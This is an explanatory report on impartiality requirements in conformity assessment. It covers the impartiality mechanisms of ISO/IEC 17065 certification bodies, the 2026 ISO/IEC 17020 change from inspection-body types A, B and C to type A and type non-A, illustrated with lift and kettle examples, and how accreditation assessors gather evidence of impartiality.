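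The looser rule seems to allow a body to write separately to a regulator, a trade association and a consumer group for their views. This is cheaper than a meeting and may attract people who would not join a committee. But the consumer group would not hear the regulator's concerns unless the body passed them on, and none of the three could ask follow-up questions about another's answer.

ISO/IEC 17065 was published between the two and falls between them in strictness. It requires a documented mechanism, which need not be a committee, with access to information and a right to act if management ignores its input. A note allows a body that also certifies management systems to use its committee under the 2011 standard for both purposes, provided the committee meets all of clause 5.2. A body that has since replaced that committee with a round of letters would have to check whether the letters still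 qualify as a mechanism for its product certification.

### Seven seats and one predominant interest

ISO does not define "predominates" or say whether the mechanism's members vote. European Accreditation's *Question 44.6 ISO/IEC 17065* (September 2022) confirms that a certification body's staff may have votes but count as a single interest. In this invented example, the kettle certification body's committee has seven seats and decides its advice by majority, so four votes are enough.

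Staff predominate by seat count only when they hold four seats, but their influence grows well before that because they are likely to vote together. The table assumes that staff always vote together and that each outsider is equally likely to vote either way.

| Staff seats | Outsiders whose support staff need | How often staff get their way | How often any one outsider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 66% | 66% |
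| 2 | 2 of 5 | 81% | 63% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 94% | 56% |
| 4 | None | 100% | 50% |

With three seats, staff are a minority but lose only if all four outsiders vote against them. An outsider on that committee gets the result they want 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% that someone without a vote would get by chance. Such a committee is hard to call balanced. A single staff seat is the only arrangement in the table that gives every member equal influence.

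A2LA suggests correcting an imbalance by weighting members' input. If a mechanism consists of two employees of the certification body and a scheme owner, each employee's input could count for half as much as the scheme owner's. Giving the two sides equal weight meets the requirement that no interest predominate, but the certification body can still block any advice it dislikes from the scheme owner by producing a tie.

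In practice, outsiders vote according to their interests rather than at random, and those interests can coincide with the certification body's. Suppose the seven seats go to two employees, the kettle manufacturer, a trade association of kettle makers, a retailer, a consumer organisation and a regulator. No interest has more than two seats. When the committee considers the expedite fee, the certification body stands to earn money from it, and the manufacturer and the trade association's members stand to get their kettles to market sooner. The two employees, the manufacturer and the trade association therefore all have a reason to support the fee, and together they hold a majority of four votes.

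ISO's note lists clients, manufacturers, suppliers and trade associations separately, which makes this easier to overlook. A body could fill four seats from the kettle industry and describe them as four interests. A better test is to ask, for each topic, which members gain if the body is lenient. By that test, the committee above is balanced on many questions but not on the expedite fee.

Absences can have the same effect. Clause 5.2 sets no quorum, so if the retailer, the consumer organisation and the regulator all miss a meeting, the remaining four could still agree on advice. A certification body could prevent this by requiring in its own rules that at least two members from outside the industry be present before the committee proceeds.

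European Accreditation also allows several employees, including top management, to attend as observers. Observers do not change the count, but the manufacturer's representative may hesitate to criticise the certification body in front of its chief executive while the manufacturer has an application pending.

### Who chooses the members, and what they see

Unless a scheme owner or authority runs the mechanism, the certification body chooses which interested parties to invite onto the committee that oversees its impartiality. Clause 5.2 does not set terms of office or specify who may remove a member. If the committee also takes part in certification decisions, clause 5.1.4 expressly leaves the body with the authority to appoint and withdraw members. A body that wanted less scrutiny could invite a consumer group known to be agreeable and stop inviting one that asked difficult questions. A committee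 shared by several certification bodies would offer some protection, because no single body could replace its members alone.

The clause does not say how often the mechanism must meet or give input. If the committee meets once a year and management introduces the expedite fee a week after a meeting, the fee could be in place for 51 weeks before members discuss it. A body that makes 20 decisions a week would have made more than 1,000 by then. Management should notice the problem sooner, because the duty to identify risks is continuous, but it would be assessing a fee that it introduced itself.

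Committee members have a right to all the information they need for their functions, but clause 5.2 does not specify who decides what they need. The certification body must make its account of impartiality risks available to them, but that account contains only the risks the body has noticed and chosen to record. To detect a tendency to favour important clients, members would need to see how often each client fails, how often a failure leads to a repeat test, and how often a manager overrules a reviewer.

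Even these figures need interpretation. Suppose the largest client submitted 100 applications last year and one failed, while five of the 100 from everyone else failed. Chance could easily produce that gap. If ten and 50 applications had failed out of 1,000 each, chance would be a poor explanation, but the large client might make better kettles. The committee could find out by having someone independent examine a sample of the close decisions. Clause 5.2 does not require such a check, but the right to necessary information gives members a reason to ask for one.

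Committee members may not know to ask. Under an older IAF rule, accreditation bodies had to verify that certification bodies had set competence criteria for committee members. In September 2025, European Accreditation said that the current standard for management-system certification bodies requires no such criteria unless members take part in certification, and that the same approach applies to ISO/IEC 17065. It said the enforceable requirement for management-system bodies is to show that they identify and consult interested parties effectively.

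A competence test could exclude the consumer representatives whom the mechanism most needs, and a representative can ask why the biggest client never fails without understanding leakage currents. But the same representative might not be able to judge the answer. If the certification body's engineers attribute every borderline pass to measurement uncertainty, a committee without a technical member has to take their word for it. ISO's note includes conformity assessment experts among the possible members, so the body could solve this by inviting one with no stake in its fees.

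### When management ignores the advice

Clause 5.2.3 gives the mechanism its only real power, the right to take independent action if top management does not follow its input. ISO's examples of such action are informing authorities, accreditation bodies and stakeholders. A complaint could put the certification body's accreditation at risk, so the right matters even if the mechanism never uses it.

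The mechanism still has to respect the confidentiality of both the client and the certification body. Under clause 4.5, almost everything the body learns about a client is confidential unless the client has published it or agreed to its release. A consumer representative who believed that a certified kettle was dangerous could not simply identify it to a newspaper. Telling the accreditation body about a general problem, such as the expedite fee, would be much easier.

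The right also belongs to the mechanism, not to its individual members. ISO does not explain how a mechanism decides to act. On the seven-seat committee, the four members who benefit from the expedite fee could vote against advising management to drop it. Management would then have no input to ignore, and the consumer organisation and the regulator could not invoke clause 5.2.3 on the committee's behalf. A certification body that took the right seriously could let any two members refer a matter to the accreditation body.

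The rest of the clause says that management should not follow input that conflicts with the body's operating procedures or other mandatory requirements. This probably means that management should not break those procedures on the committee's suggestion in a particular case, but can follow advice to change them. Read literally, the clause would let a body write the expedite fee into its procedures and then reject advice to abolish it because the advice conflicts with them. That would make little sense, since the mechanism is meant to provide input on policies under clause 5.2.1.

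Management should also document why it rejected such input and keep the record for review. A2LA points out that "should" marks a recommendation in the standard, so a body that keeps no such record has not broken a requirement. The members may then have to decide whether to go to the accreditation body without seeing management's reasons in writing.

### What the revision changes

The revision seems likely to leave this structure in place. When ISO members voted on the draft amendment, from August to October 2025, IAS expected no major structural changes and no need for a full transition programme. The consolidated edition that replaced the amendment has a similarly narrow scope.

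The contents list of the 2026 final draft, which DIN (2026) published with the German version, fits this account. Clause 4.2 is still titled management of impartiality, and clause 5.2 mechanism for safeguarding impartiality. The wording under these headings may have changed, but if ISO had replaced the mechanism with the consultation now used for management systems, JSA's list of changes would probably have included it.

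The draft amendment's most relevant change may be to the definition of objectivity. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1* (2025), a summary by a seller of standards, the draft definition focuses on freedom from bias, where the 2012 edition refers to conflicts of interest. This would put more weight on the result and less on the relationship behind it, although the relationship is easier to check. The bans in clause 4.2 limit the practical effect, since they apply whether or not anyone is biased.

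The new clause 8.8 replaces preventive actions with a process for identifying risks and opportunities and responding to them in proportion. It is part of the general management system and covers impartiality as well as matters such as staffing and computer failures. Clause 4.2.3 already requires certification bodies to identify impartiality risks continuously, so the new clause should add little to that duty.

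The draft amendment also replaced references to ISO/IEC 17021 with references to ISO/IEC 17021-1. This affects the note allowing one committee to serve both product and management-system certification, because the newer standard no longer requires a committee. ISO could drop the note or rewrite it to refer to consultation. If ISO rewrote it, certification bodies might read the note as permission to replace their committees with consultation by letter, even if the requirements of clause 5.2 did not change.

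## Inspection bodies: from types A, B and C to type A and type non-A in ISO/IEC 17020

Many inspectors work for companies that make, own or maintain the things they inspect. ISO lets laboratories manage such ties through their own risk analysis, but prohibits many of them for certification bodies. Its approach to inspection bodies falls between these two, with different structural rules for each independence category. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 has types A, B and C, and the 2026 edition has type A and type non-A.

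Lifts illustrate these rules well. A lift needs inspection for decades after it leaves the factory, and its maker, its maintenance firm, the building's owner and outside specialists may all employ people who can inspect it.

### Types A, B and C in the 2012 edition

Clause 4.1.6 of the 2012 edition requires an inspection body to be as independent as the conditions of its work demand, and to meet the matching requirements in Annex A. ISO describes types A, B and C as "essentially a measure of their independence" and adds that demonstrable independence may strengthen clients' confidence in a body's impartiality. ISO (1998) had already adopted the types with the text of a European standard, EN 45004.

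| Type | Position | Customers | Main rules in Annex A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of the parties; performs third-party inspections | Anyone | The body, its staff and its legal entity may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items; no link through which a company that does so could influence a result |
| B | A separate and identifiable part of an organisation involved with the items | Only its parent organisation | Clear separation of inspectors from other functions; the body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, use or maintain the items |
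| C | An identifiable, but not necessarily separate, part of such an organisation | Its parent, others or both | Adequate segregation of inspection from other activities; nobody inspects an item they have worked on, unless regulation allows it |

A type B body is an in-house inspection unit. A lift maker's unit that checks new lifts before delivery performs first-party inspections, while a hospital group's unit that checks the lifts the group has bought performs second-party inspections. Either can be type B if the organisation chart and reporting lines separate its inspectors from the organisation's other staff. The list of activities forbidden to type B bodies does not include buying or owning the items they inspect, probably because an in-house unit often belongs to the company that owns them.

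The rules for type C bodies are looser than those for type B. If two fitters at a lift maintenance firm each service 50 lifts, a type C body could let each inspect the other's 50, because Annex A only stops its people from inspecting items they have worked on themselves. A type B body could not allow this, because its inspectors may not maintain the kind of item they inspect. The type C body would still have to treat the swap as a risk to impartiality under clause 4.1, since a fitter may be reluctant to fail the lifts of a colleague who may soon inspect his.

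ISO notes that inspections by a type C body cannot count as third-party inspections. Inspections by a type B body cannot either, because clause 4.1.6 limits type B bodies to first- and second-party work.

### How ILAC reads the type A rules

ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), often called P15, treats two of the type A requirements as yes-or-no questions: whether the body or its staff work on the items it inspects (A.1 b), and whether its legal entity does (A.1 c). A firm that inspects lifts and also maintains a few must stop the maintenance to keep type A status, and having a second inspector countersign its reports is not enough. ILAC is more flexible about links to other companies (A.1 d), which a body can address through control measures.

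The wording of the ban leaves open whether "the items inspected" are the individual items a body inspects or all items of that kind. ILAC takes them to be the whole category named in the body's accreditation, such as pressure vessels. If the phrase meant individual lifts, a firm could maintain lifts in one city, inspect different ones in another and still be type A. ILAC says the aim is to prevent influence on the market or from it. A firm that sells lifts, for example, gains when a competitor's lift fails inspection, even if it never worked on that lift.

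This reasoning is strongest in markets with few suppliers, and ILAC gives lifts as an example. In a market with four lift makers, an inspector working for one of them could seriously harm the other three. ILAC applies the same reading to food and farming, although a farmer who inspects other farms has much less to gain from failing one of several thousand competitors. ILAC accepts that this reading can make type A hard to achieve in sectors where most people qualified to inspect also work with the items they would inspect, and it offers type C as the alternative.

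ILAC also counts consultancy on the design, manufacture, installation or maintenance of the items as a conflicting activity. Notes in the 2012 edition let a type A body explain its findings and clarify requirements, as certification bodies may. It may also own items that it needs for its own operations, such as a lift in the offices of a lift inspection firm.

Type A status removes only certain risks. For example, a type A firm may still depend on one lift maker for most of its fees. ILAC requires a risk analysis from all three types and considers the impartiality and competence requirements the same for types A and C. Inspectors can face threats or bribes from people with no link to the firm, and ILAC advises bodies to record these and how they responded. It warns that written policies on conflicts of interest may not show that inspectors have the integrity the standard requires.

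### Impartiality for every body, independence by type

The 2012 edition covers impartiality and independence in a single clause. The 2026 edition keeps only impartiality in clause 4.1 and moves independence to clause 5.1 and Annex A. ISO states in the introduction that the types reflect the level of independence and that the impartiality requirements apply equally to both types. ISO's final draft of November 2025 also drops "independence" from the list of words that help convey what impartiality means, as ISO/IEC 17025 had already done.

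Clause 4.1 now refers to threats to impartiality instead of risks. Its requirements for monitoring relationships and for structure closely resemble those for laboratories. It also forbids inspection bodies from paying people involved in inspection in a way that influences results. For example, a lift inspection firm could not give its inspectors a bonus for each lift that passes.

Accreditation bodies disagree about how much of this is new. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) classifies the changes to clause 4.1 as editorial, while A2LA says the revision strengthened the concept of impartiality and mentions organisational relationships, outsourcing and financial pressures. The text mostly supports NATA, because the rules on pay and structure come from other clauses of the 2012 edition.

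Clause 4.1.4 is the exception. The 2012 edition, like the laboratory standard, did not specify how small a minimised risk had to be. The 2026 edition requires the body to eliminate or minimise the effect of a threat "so that the impartiality is not compromised". Suppose an inspection firm earns 55% of its revenue from one lift maker and has taken every precaution it can. It could have argued under the 2012 edition that it had minimised the risk, but that is no longer enough if the remaining pressure still compromises its judgement. Assessors have no better way than before to find out whether the firm's judgement is compromised.

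Clause 8.7.2 of the 2026 edition also adds threats to impartiality to the management review, in which a body's managers periodically examine how well its system works. The recorded inputs to the review must now include the results of identifying threats and the conclusions drawn from them. ILAC had recommended nearly the same thing for the 2012 edition, so many bodies probably do it already. Because it is now compulsory, managers cannot leave the analysis to a quality officer and later claim they did not know about the threats. The requirement is less useful where the managers themselves are the threat, for instance because they negotiate the largest client's contract.

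Clause 5.1 requires a body to meet the independence requirements that fit the conditions under which it inspects, and any that an inspection scheme adds. A note confirms that one body can meet different requirements for different activities. A firm that maintains boilers but not lifts could inspect lifts as a type A body and boilers as a type non-A body. ILAC allowed such combinations under the 2012 edition but did not let a body offer two types for the same activity. If it had, a firm could have shown regulators its type A status and done the same work for other clients under looser rules.

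### What type A requires in 2026

Section A.1 of the new Annex A keeps the four-part structure of the old one. NATA says the requirement has been clarified but not changed, although it also classifies the change as major.

Under A.1 a), the body must be independent of the parties involved. NATA says that these parties now include purchasers and regulators, but not the general public. If the public were included, no lift inspectorate could qualify as type A, because its inspectors use lifts too. A property company that buys hundreds of lifts could not own a type A lift inspectorate, because it is a purchaser. It is less clear whether a state inspectorate could be type A if it sits inside the ministry that enforces the lift rules, and NATA does not discuss this case.

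Under A.1 b), neither the body nor its staff may take part in activities that could conflict with their independence of judgement. The clause lists the same eight activities: design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use and maintenance. A.1 c) extends the ban to the whole legal entity, so a lift maker's inspection department cannot be type A, even if it has its own building and its head reports directly to the board.

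Both bans now cover the item inspected "or similar competitive items". This wording rules out the argument that a lift maker's inspection department can have type A status for inspecting competitors' lifts because its company did not make them. Previously, only ILAC's guidance ruled this out.

The 2026 wording differs from ILAC's, which ties the ban to the items named in the body's accreditation. Under ILAC's wording, a firm accredited to inspect only hydraulic lifts, which a piston raises, could arguably maintain traction lifts, which hang from ropes, and remain type A. The 2026 wording should rule this out, because the two kinds of lift compete for many of the same buildings. It may be more permissive in other cases. A firm that inspects passenger lifts could argue that the goods lifts it maintains do not compete with them, whereas under ILAC's reading an accreditation for "lifts" would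 have covered both.

A.1 d) forbids four kinds of link to a separate company that makes, maintains or otherwise works with the items or competing ones. In this table, the examples of the first two exceptions come from the 2012 edition, and the rest are invented.

| Forbidden link | Exception | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | The owners have no ability to influence the outcome of an inspection | A holding company owns both firms, but neither it nor the sister company can influence an inspection |
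| Board members appointed by common owners | Their functions have no influence on the outcome | A bank's appointee watches how a company is managed but takes no part in decisions |
| Reporting directly to the same higher management | That management cannot influence the outcome; reporting on matters unrelated to the items is allowed | The heads of both firms report to one executive about pensions and office leases |
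| Any other means of influencing the outcome | None | A contract gives a lift maker authority over the inspection body |

The exceptions depend on whether an owner or manager is able to influence the outcome of an inspection. A holding company that could dismiss the chief inspector is able to do so even if it has never interfered with an inspection, so the inspection firm is not type A. An assessor can look for that ability in articles of association, shareholder agreements and appointment rules.

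ISO's holding company is nonetheless hard to imagine. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiaries' directors, who choose the managers, who set the inspectors' pay. Each step gives the parent some influence over the inspectors, even if no document lets it change a report. ISO does not explain how to prevent this influence. A parent could perhaps let outsiders appoint the inspection firm's directors, but few owners would pay for a company they do not control. Assessors would seldom grant the exception if they read it literally, but would grant it often if they asked only whether the parent could change an individual report.

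The last kind of link has changed most. The 2012 edition referred to contractual commitments or other means that may be able to influence an outcome. The 2026 edition covers any means that can give the other company that ability, such as a contract that gives it control or authority over the inspection body. An ordinary order for inspections gives a lift maker no such ability, control or authority. If it did, no firm that a lift maker pays could be type A. A contract would come much closer to control if it let the lift maker approve reports before they reached the building's owner, or replace inspectors it disliked.

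A lift maker that supplies 55% of an inspection firm's revenue falls between these cases. It has no contractual authority over the firm, but it can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Because the clause is "not limited to" contracts that give control, an assessor could treat this dependence as a forbidden means of influence. But the assessor would have to decide what share of revenue is too much, because ISO gives no figure. Most assessors would probably find it easier to treat the dependence as a threat to impartiality under clause 4.1, which leaves the firm's type A status intact.

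### Type non-A and the lost type B rules

Type non-A covers every inspection body that does not meet A.1. Section A.2 sets two requirements for these bodies, which NATA traces to the old rules for type C. First, the organisation must adequately separate responsibilities and accountabilities for inspection from those for its other activities. Second, nobody may inspect an item that they designed, made, supplied, installed, serviced or maintained, unless an exception applies.

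The text is nearly the same as in 2012, with two substantive changes. One is that the legal entity to which the inspection body belongs, rather than the inspection body itself, must now provide the safeguards. This is an improvement because a lift maker, for example, can change its reporting lines, but the head of its inspection unit usually cannot.

The 2026 edition widens the exception that lets the same person work on an item and inspect it. In the 2012 edition, only a regulatory requirement could allow this, which ILAC took to mean legislation or a regulator's public guidance. Now a scheme requirement is enough, provided the arrangement does not compromise the results. ISO says that schemes can operate at the level of an industry sector, so an association of lift makers could in principle write one that lets fitters inspect their own installations. This may be the only practical way to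 get a lift inspected on a remote island with one qualified fitter, but the industry that grants the exception would also save money by using it.

The stricter rules for type B have no equivalent in the new annex.

| Type B in 2012 | Type non-A in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspects only for its parent organisation | May inspect for anyone |
| Organisational identification and reporting methods must clearly separate inspectors from other staff | The legal entity must ensure adequate segregation |
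| Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, use or maintain the items inspected | Nobody may inspect an item that they have worked on themselves, unless a scheme allows it |

The change in the last row weakens the protection most. Under the type B rules, an in-house lift inspector did no other work on lifts and had no installation targets to meet. Under the type non-A rules, the inspector's company could have its fitters inspect one another's lifts. It would still have to address the threat to impartiality under clause 4.1, but Annex A would no longer prohibit the arrangement.

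The new edition adds one small protection for in-house units. The 2012 edition exempted a body from documenting its contractual conditions when it inspected for its own legal entity, but clause 5.2.5 now requires internal agreements in that case. A lift maker's agreement could state that production managers may not overrule a failed inspection, although the clause does not require any particular content.

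The draft that ISO put to a vote in February 2025 contained an Annex C on the reasons for the change, its effect on stakeholders, and issues to consider when defining additional requirements for former type B bodies and, separately, for former type C bodies. The published edition has no Annex C. A scheme owner can still impose stricter independence requirements through clause 5.1, but has to work out what they should be.

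### Four lift inspectors under both editions

The first of four hypothetical inspection bodies is a lift maker's own unit, which inspects 500 lifts a year for its parent and whose inspectors do no other work on lifts. The second is the same unit after it starts selling inspections to other companies. The third is an independent firm with no ties to anyone in the lift business. The fourth is identical to the third, except that a lift maker owns 20% of its shares.

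| Inspection body | 2012 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| In-house unit serving only its parent | Type B | Type non-A |
| The same unit, also selling to others | Type C | Type non-A |
| Independent firm | Type A | Type A |
| 20% owned by a lift maker that cannot influence results | Type A | Type A |
| 20% owned by a lift maker that can influence results | No clear category | Type non-A |

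Under the 2012 edition, the in-house unit loses its type B status when it takes its first outside job, even though the other 500 inspections continue as before. This is because a type B body may serve only its parent, and ILAC does not allow two types for one activity. Under the 2026 edition, the unit is type non-A both before and after it takes the outside job.

However, the outside work creates a new conflict. While the unit served only its parent, the main danger was that it would pass a faulty lift to avoid a delay. Once it inspects lifts in other people's buildings, it may also be tempted to fail a competitor's lift so that its parent can sell the owner a new one. The move from type B to type C alerted customers that the unit's position had changed. Under the new edition, customers would have to know that the unit belongs to a lift maker and recognize the danger themselves.

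The independent firm is type A under both editions. It still has to analyse threats from its clients, its staff and its fees.

The inspection firm partly owned by the lift maker is the hardest case. Common ownership strictly means that one owner holds shares in both companies, which is not the arrangement here. But A.1 d) also covers any other means of influence, and A.1 a) requires independence from the parties, so the firm's type still depends on whether the lift maker can influence the outcome of an inspection.

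Annex A sets no percentage, and how much influence a 20% stake gives depends on who owns the rest. If a founder owns the other 80%, the lift maker cannot win an ordinary vote. If 80 people own 1% each and half of them vote, the lift maker casts 20 of the 60 votes and needs the support of only 11 of the 40 small shareholders. It could then choose directors who want to please it. A seat on the board, a loan to the firm or a right to approve the budget would give it influence even without a majority.

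The firm could try to keep its type A status through control measures, which ILAC accepts for links to other companies. The lift maker could give up its voting rights and any board seat, and the firm could give its technical manager sole authority over results. An assessor might then accept that the lift maker has a financial interest in the firm but cannot influence its inspections. The firm would have to maintain these measures and review them whenever shares changed hands.

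If the lift maker keeps its influence, the firm does not clearly fit any type in the 2012 edition. It cannot be type A, and type B and C bodies must be part of an organisation that makes or maintains lifts, which the firm is not. An accreditation body could call it type C by reading "organization" loosely enough to include a minority shareholder. The 2026 edition removes the difficulty because any body that fails A.1 is type non-A.

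But the type non-A rules barely address the lift maker's influence over this firm. They require inspection to be kept separate from other activities, which the firm doesn't have, and they stop people from inspecting lifts they have installed, which none of its inspectors do. The firm would therefore satisfy A.2 without any change to the lift maker's shareholding, and only clause 4.1 would require it to deal with the lift maker's influence. The same would be true of an AI evaluator that trains no models but works on a developer's terms.

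### Whether the merger was a good idea

ISO says it cut the categories from three to two to reduce ambiguity and make practical application easier. The distinction between types B and C could cause needless trouble. A type B body had to be a "separate and identifiable" part of its organisation, while a type C body had to be identifiable but not necessarily separate, so an assessor had to decide how much separation was enough. A unit that carried out a single inspection for another company could end up in a different category. The letters also looked like grades, with C as the worst, although the impartiality requirements were the same for all three types.

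Accreditation bodies treat the change as substantial. *Transition Requirements for Inspection Bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), from the Irish accreditation body INAB, lists the new independence model first among the main changes and calls the whole revision "structural and conceptual". ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020* tells inspection bodies to expect notable changes in how assessors evaluate independence and organisational relationships.

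The merger has not settled who qualifies as type A, which is the most important question. ILAC acknowledged that even the yes-or-no requirements can sometimes be complex to assess, and the exceptions for harmless links still depend on whether an owner can influence results. European Accreditation trained over 80 participants in the new edition in July 2026. As a follow-up, it plans to collect practical cases that need interpretation so that its members can agree on an approach (EA, 2026).

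The change mainly disadvantages people who rely on the certificate. Under the 2012 edition, a safety regulator could tell from the label "type B" that the inspectors worked only for their parent organisation, reported separately and did no other work on lifts. "Type non-A" could describe that unit, a maintenance firm whose fitters inspect one another's lifts, or a specialist firm with a lift maker among its shareholders. These bodies have different conflicts of interest and need different safeguards, but a reader cannot tell from the label which kind produced the report.

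The merger also removes a reason to keep the stricter arrangements. A lift maker that pays 12 inspectors only to inspect could save money by letting them install lifts on quiet days. Under the 2012 edition, the unit would have lost its type B status for this, but now the category on its certificate would stay the same. Some companies will keep the separation because they want honest information about their own lifts, but they can no longer use the accreditation category to prove to others that they do so.

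ISO could have removed much of the ambiguity and given up less by redefining type C as every body that is neither type A nor type B. The firm with the influential shareholder would then have been type C. In-house units that wanted to show stricter separation could have kept type B, and an assessor who doubted that a unit was separate enough could have accredited it as type C. There would still have been some disputes over the line between B and C, but only for bodies that chose to claim type B.

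Bodies may stay accredited to the 2012 edition until March 2029, so for now readers will see both sets of types. A unit that changes from type B to type non-A may seem to have become less independent, even if nothing about it has changed. An accredited body can avoid that impression by describing its ownership, customers and reporting lines in its reports.

Regulators can recover the lost information by writing the old type B conditions into their schemes. If they want an outside inspector, they also need to specify type A. An annex in the European version of ISO's text matches the EU's independence rule for notified bodies, the organisations that assess products under EU law, with clause 5.1 and all of Annex A, which contains the requirements for both types. A regulator that asks only for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020 could therefore receive a report from the lift maker's own unit.

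## How accreditation assessors check impartiality

The standards leave much of the protection of impartiality to the bodies they cover, so part of an assessor's job is to judge whether a body's risk analysis is serious or just neatly presented. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, sets out the steps of an assessment and lets the accreditation body choose among techniques such as file reviews, interviews and witnessing. In this example, the 12-person laboratory that earns 55% of its revenue from one kettle manufacturer has finished its risk register and applies for accreditation.

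### From application to decision

The laboratory first describes its legal status, its activities and the tests it wants accredited. The accreditation body proposes a team, usually with one assessor for the management requirements and another who knows the tests. The laboratory learns their names in advance and can object, for example if one of them works for a competitor. Some accreditation bodies also ask about independence at this stage. MCINET's *Evaluation des critères d'indépendance*, a Moroccan form for inspection bodies, covers first applications, extensions and renewals.

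The assessors then read the documents. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Assessment Worksheet* (2026) lists each impartiality clause for inspection bodies, with blank columns beside it. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), an Indian form for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires a policy on managing conflicts of interest and includes a ban on consultancy for such systems. An assessor can confirm from the documents that the policy exists, but not that staff have followed the ban. The IAS checklist for certification bodies therefore has separate boxes for the document review and the visit under every clause, and a body that passes the document review can still fail the visit.

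During the visit, the assessors interview staff, follow individual jobs through the files and watch some of the work. They record a finding for each requirement that the laboratory does not meet. The laboratory then has to work out the cause and propose a correction. The accreditation body can reject the proposal but does not choose the correction itself. *EA/CC FAQs* (2014), a collection of answers from European Accreditation's certification committee, says that an accreditation body may not tell a certification body to suspend even an unsound certificate, although suspension may turn out to be the right response to a finding. Deadlines can be short. For example, UKAS allows one month for evidence in assessments for the move to the new inspection standard.

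People who took no part in the assessment make the accreditation decision. Cofrac's *12ème forum Accréditation & Certifications* (2025) breaks down 531 decisions on certification bodies: 210 favourable, 248 favourable with conditions, 42 unfavourable with conditions and 31 unfavourable. About 86% were favourable, with or without conditions. Cofrac does not specify how many of the unfavourable decisions were based on impartiality.

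An accreditation cycle lasts at most five years, with further assessments in between. According to Cofrac's *Accréditation et Inspection* (2025), inspection bodies past their first cycle are moving from an assessment every 15 months to one every 20, with some exceptions. Cofrac will also adjust the length and content of each assessment to the body's risks, including those from its other activities and any information that outsiders send in. This should direct attention to the bodies that need it. But an inspection body's dependence on one client can grow considerably in 20 months, and only its own managers are likely to notice before the next assessment.

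### What each kind of evidence can show

Assessors have to judge impartiality from indirect evidence. The table lists the main evidence for the kettle laboratory, plus committee minutes for the certification body that uses the laboratory's reports.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company register and ownership chart | Who owns the body and who sits on its board | Influence without shares, such as 55% of revenue |
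| Client contracts | A client's right to withhold payment or approve a report | A threat made by telephone |
| Pay rules | A bonus for passes or for keeping a client | A promotion that depends on the client's goodwill |
| Declarations of interest | Ties that staff admit to | Ties that they hide or think harmless |
| Risk register | The risks that managers noticed and their planned response | Risks they left out, and safeguards nobody uses |
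| Committee minutes | Who attended and what they advised | Figures that members never received |
| Management review records | That managers discussed the risks | Whether the discussion could have changed anything |
| Staff interviews | Whether testers know the rules and can describe a dispute | What they will not tell a visitor whose verdict affects their jobs |
| Witnessed work | Whether the tester follows the method and records every run | How the same tester works alone |

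Each of these is weak alone, and assessors learn more by comparing them. ACCREDIA tells its assessors to compare the laboratory's entry in the company register with its risk analysis. If the register lists equipment sales and the analysis does not mention them, the assessor has found a gap without needing anyone's cooperation. For staff with ties to other companies, ACCREDIA also has assessors check CVs and employment contracts, which can reveal a former employer missing from a declaration but not a conflict of interest through a spouse.

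A certification body's ownership chart can be accurate without revealing a conflict of interest. European Accreditation's certification committee considered a certification body whose subsidiary issued certificates through a marketing partner. One of the partner's shareholders also owned most of a management consultancy, and she sold clients both consultancy and a route to certification. The committee found a clear conflict of interest that would not meet the standard for management-system certification. She is not described as owning any part of the certification body or its subsidiary, so a chart of those two companies might not have shown the conflict. To find it, an assessor would have had to identify the partner from the sales contract and then look up its shareholders.

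Declarations of interest also go out of date. Certification bodies told the same committee that they could not keep a permanent record of freelance auditors' consultancy work. The committee allowed them to update the record each time they use an auditor. This is practical, but the record is accurate only if the auditor remembers and discloses all of that work each time.

Risk registers have a different weakness, because managers may write them to satisfy the assessor. UKAS's *Common pitfalls in ISO/IEC 17025 assessments* describes laboratories that treat risk management as a compliance exercise, overlook risks to impartiality and let their registers become "outdated and forgotten". Other records may not reveal the problem. UKAS gives the examples of an internal audit that reused the same checklist every year and management reviews that found the system "performing as required" without fully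 examining trends or risks. The register, audit report and review minutes from such a laboratory could all agree because nobody had properly checked for problems when writing them.

An assessor can test a register by checking one entry against the laboratory's records. In its register, the kettle laboratory commits to giving a written technical reason for every repeated test. The assessor could count the runs stored in the measuring instrument and compare them with those in the reports and the log of repeats. If the instrument holds 230 runs and the reports and log account for only 215, the laboratory has to explain the other 15. Interviews can also reveal gaps. In another of UKAS's examples, new staff had rewritten procedures to streamline the business, and assessors found out only by talking to them that nobody had told these staff about some of the requirements, including impartiality.

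### Watching the work and the committee

Assessors get closest to the judgement that the standards are meant to protect when they witness audits, meaning they watch auditors at work. The French accreditation body Cofrac witnessed audits under Qualiopi, a quality certification for training providers, and found problems with how deeply auditors investigated and how long they stayed. Its assessors also combined data from several certification bodies and found separate audits that the same auditor had supposedly carried out on the same dates, which no single body's files would have shown.

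Since January 2026, Cofrac has been able to make "confirmation visits", in which its assessors go with the certification body to a certified training provider and check that the audit report matches what they find there. Reasons for a visit include a report that cites a non-existent website, or one whose descriptions could fit any provider. These visits address the main weakness of witnessing, because the auditor wrote the report without knowing that anyone would check it. They work best against invented audits, and it would be harder to catch an auditor who did visit but understated a weakness.

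Which work assessors choose to witness also matters. European Accreditation's committee suggested choosing audits by the client's size and complexity, recent changes, earlier findings and whether the client was new. These criteria are sensible for checking competence, but they leave out how much the client pays the certification body. To check the kettle laboratory's impartiality, an assessor would do better to watch the same test done for the manufacturer that supplies 55% of revenue and for a client that supplies 2%, and compare how the engineer handles a doubtful reading in each.

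Accreditation bodies may also watch a certification body's impartiality committee at work. Some certification bodies questioned this, and the committee at European Accreditation agreed that the accreditation body decides whether to do so, for example when documents do not give enough assurance. The question concerned management-system certification under an older standard, but the reasoning, that the accreditation body decides how to obtain its evidence, should apply equally to product certification.

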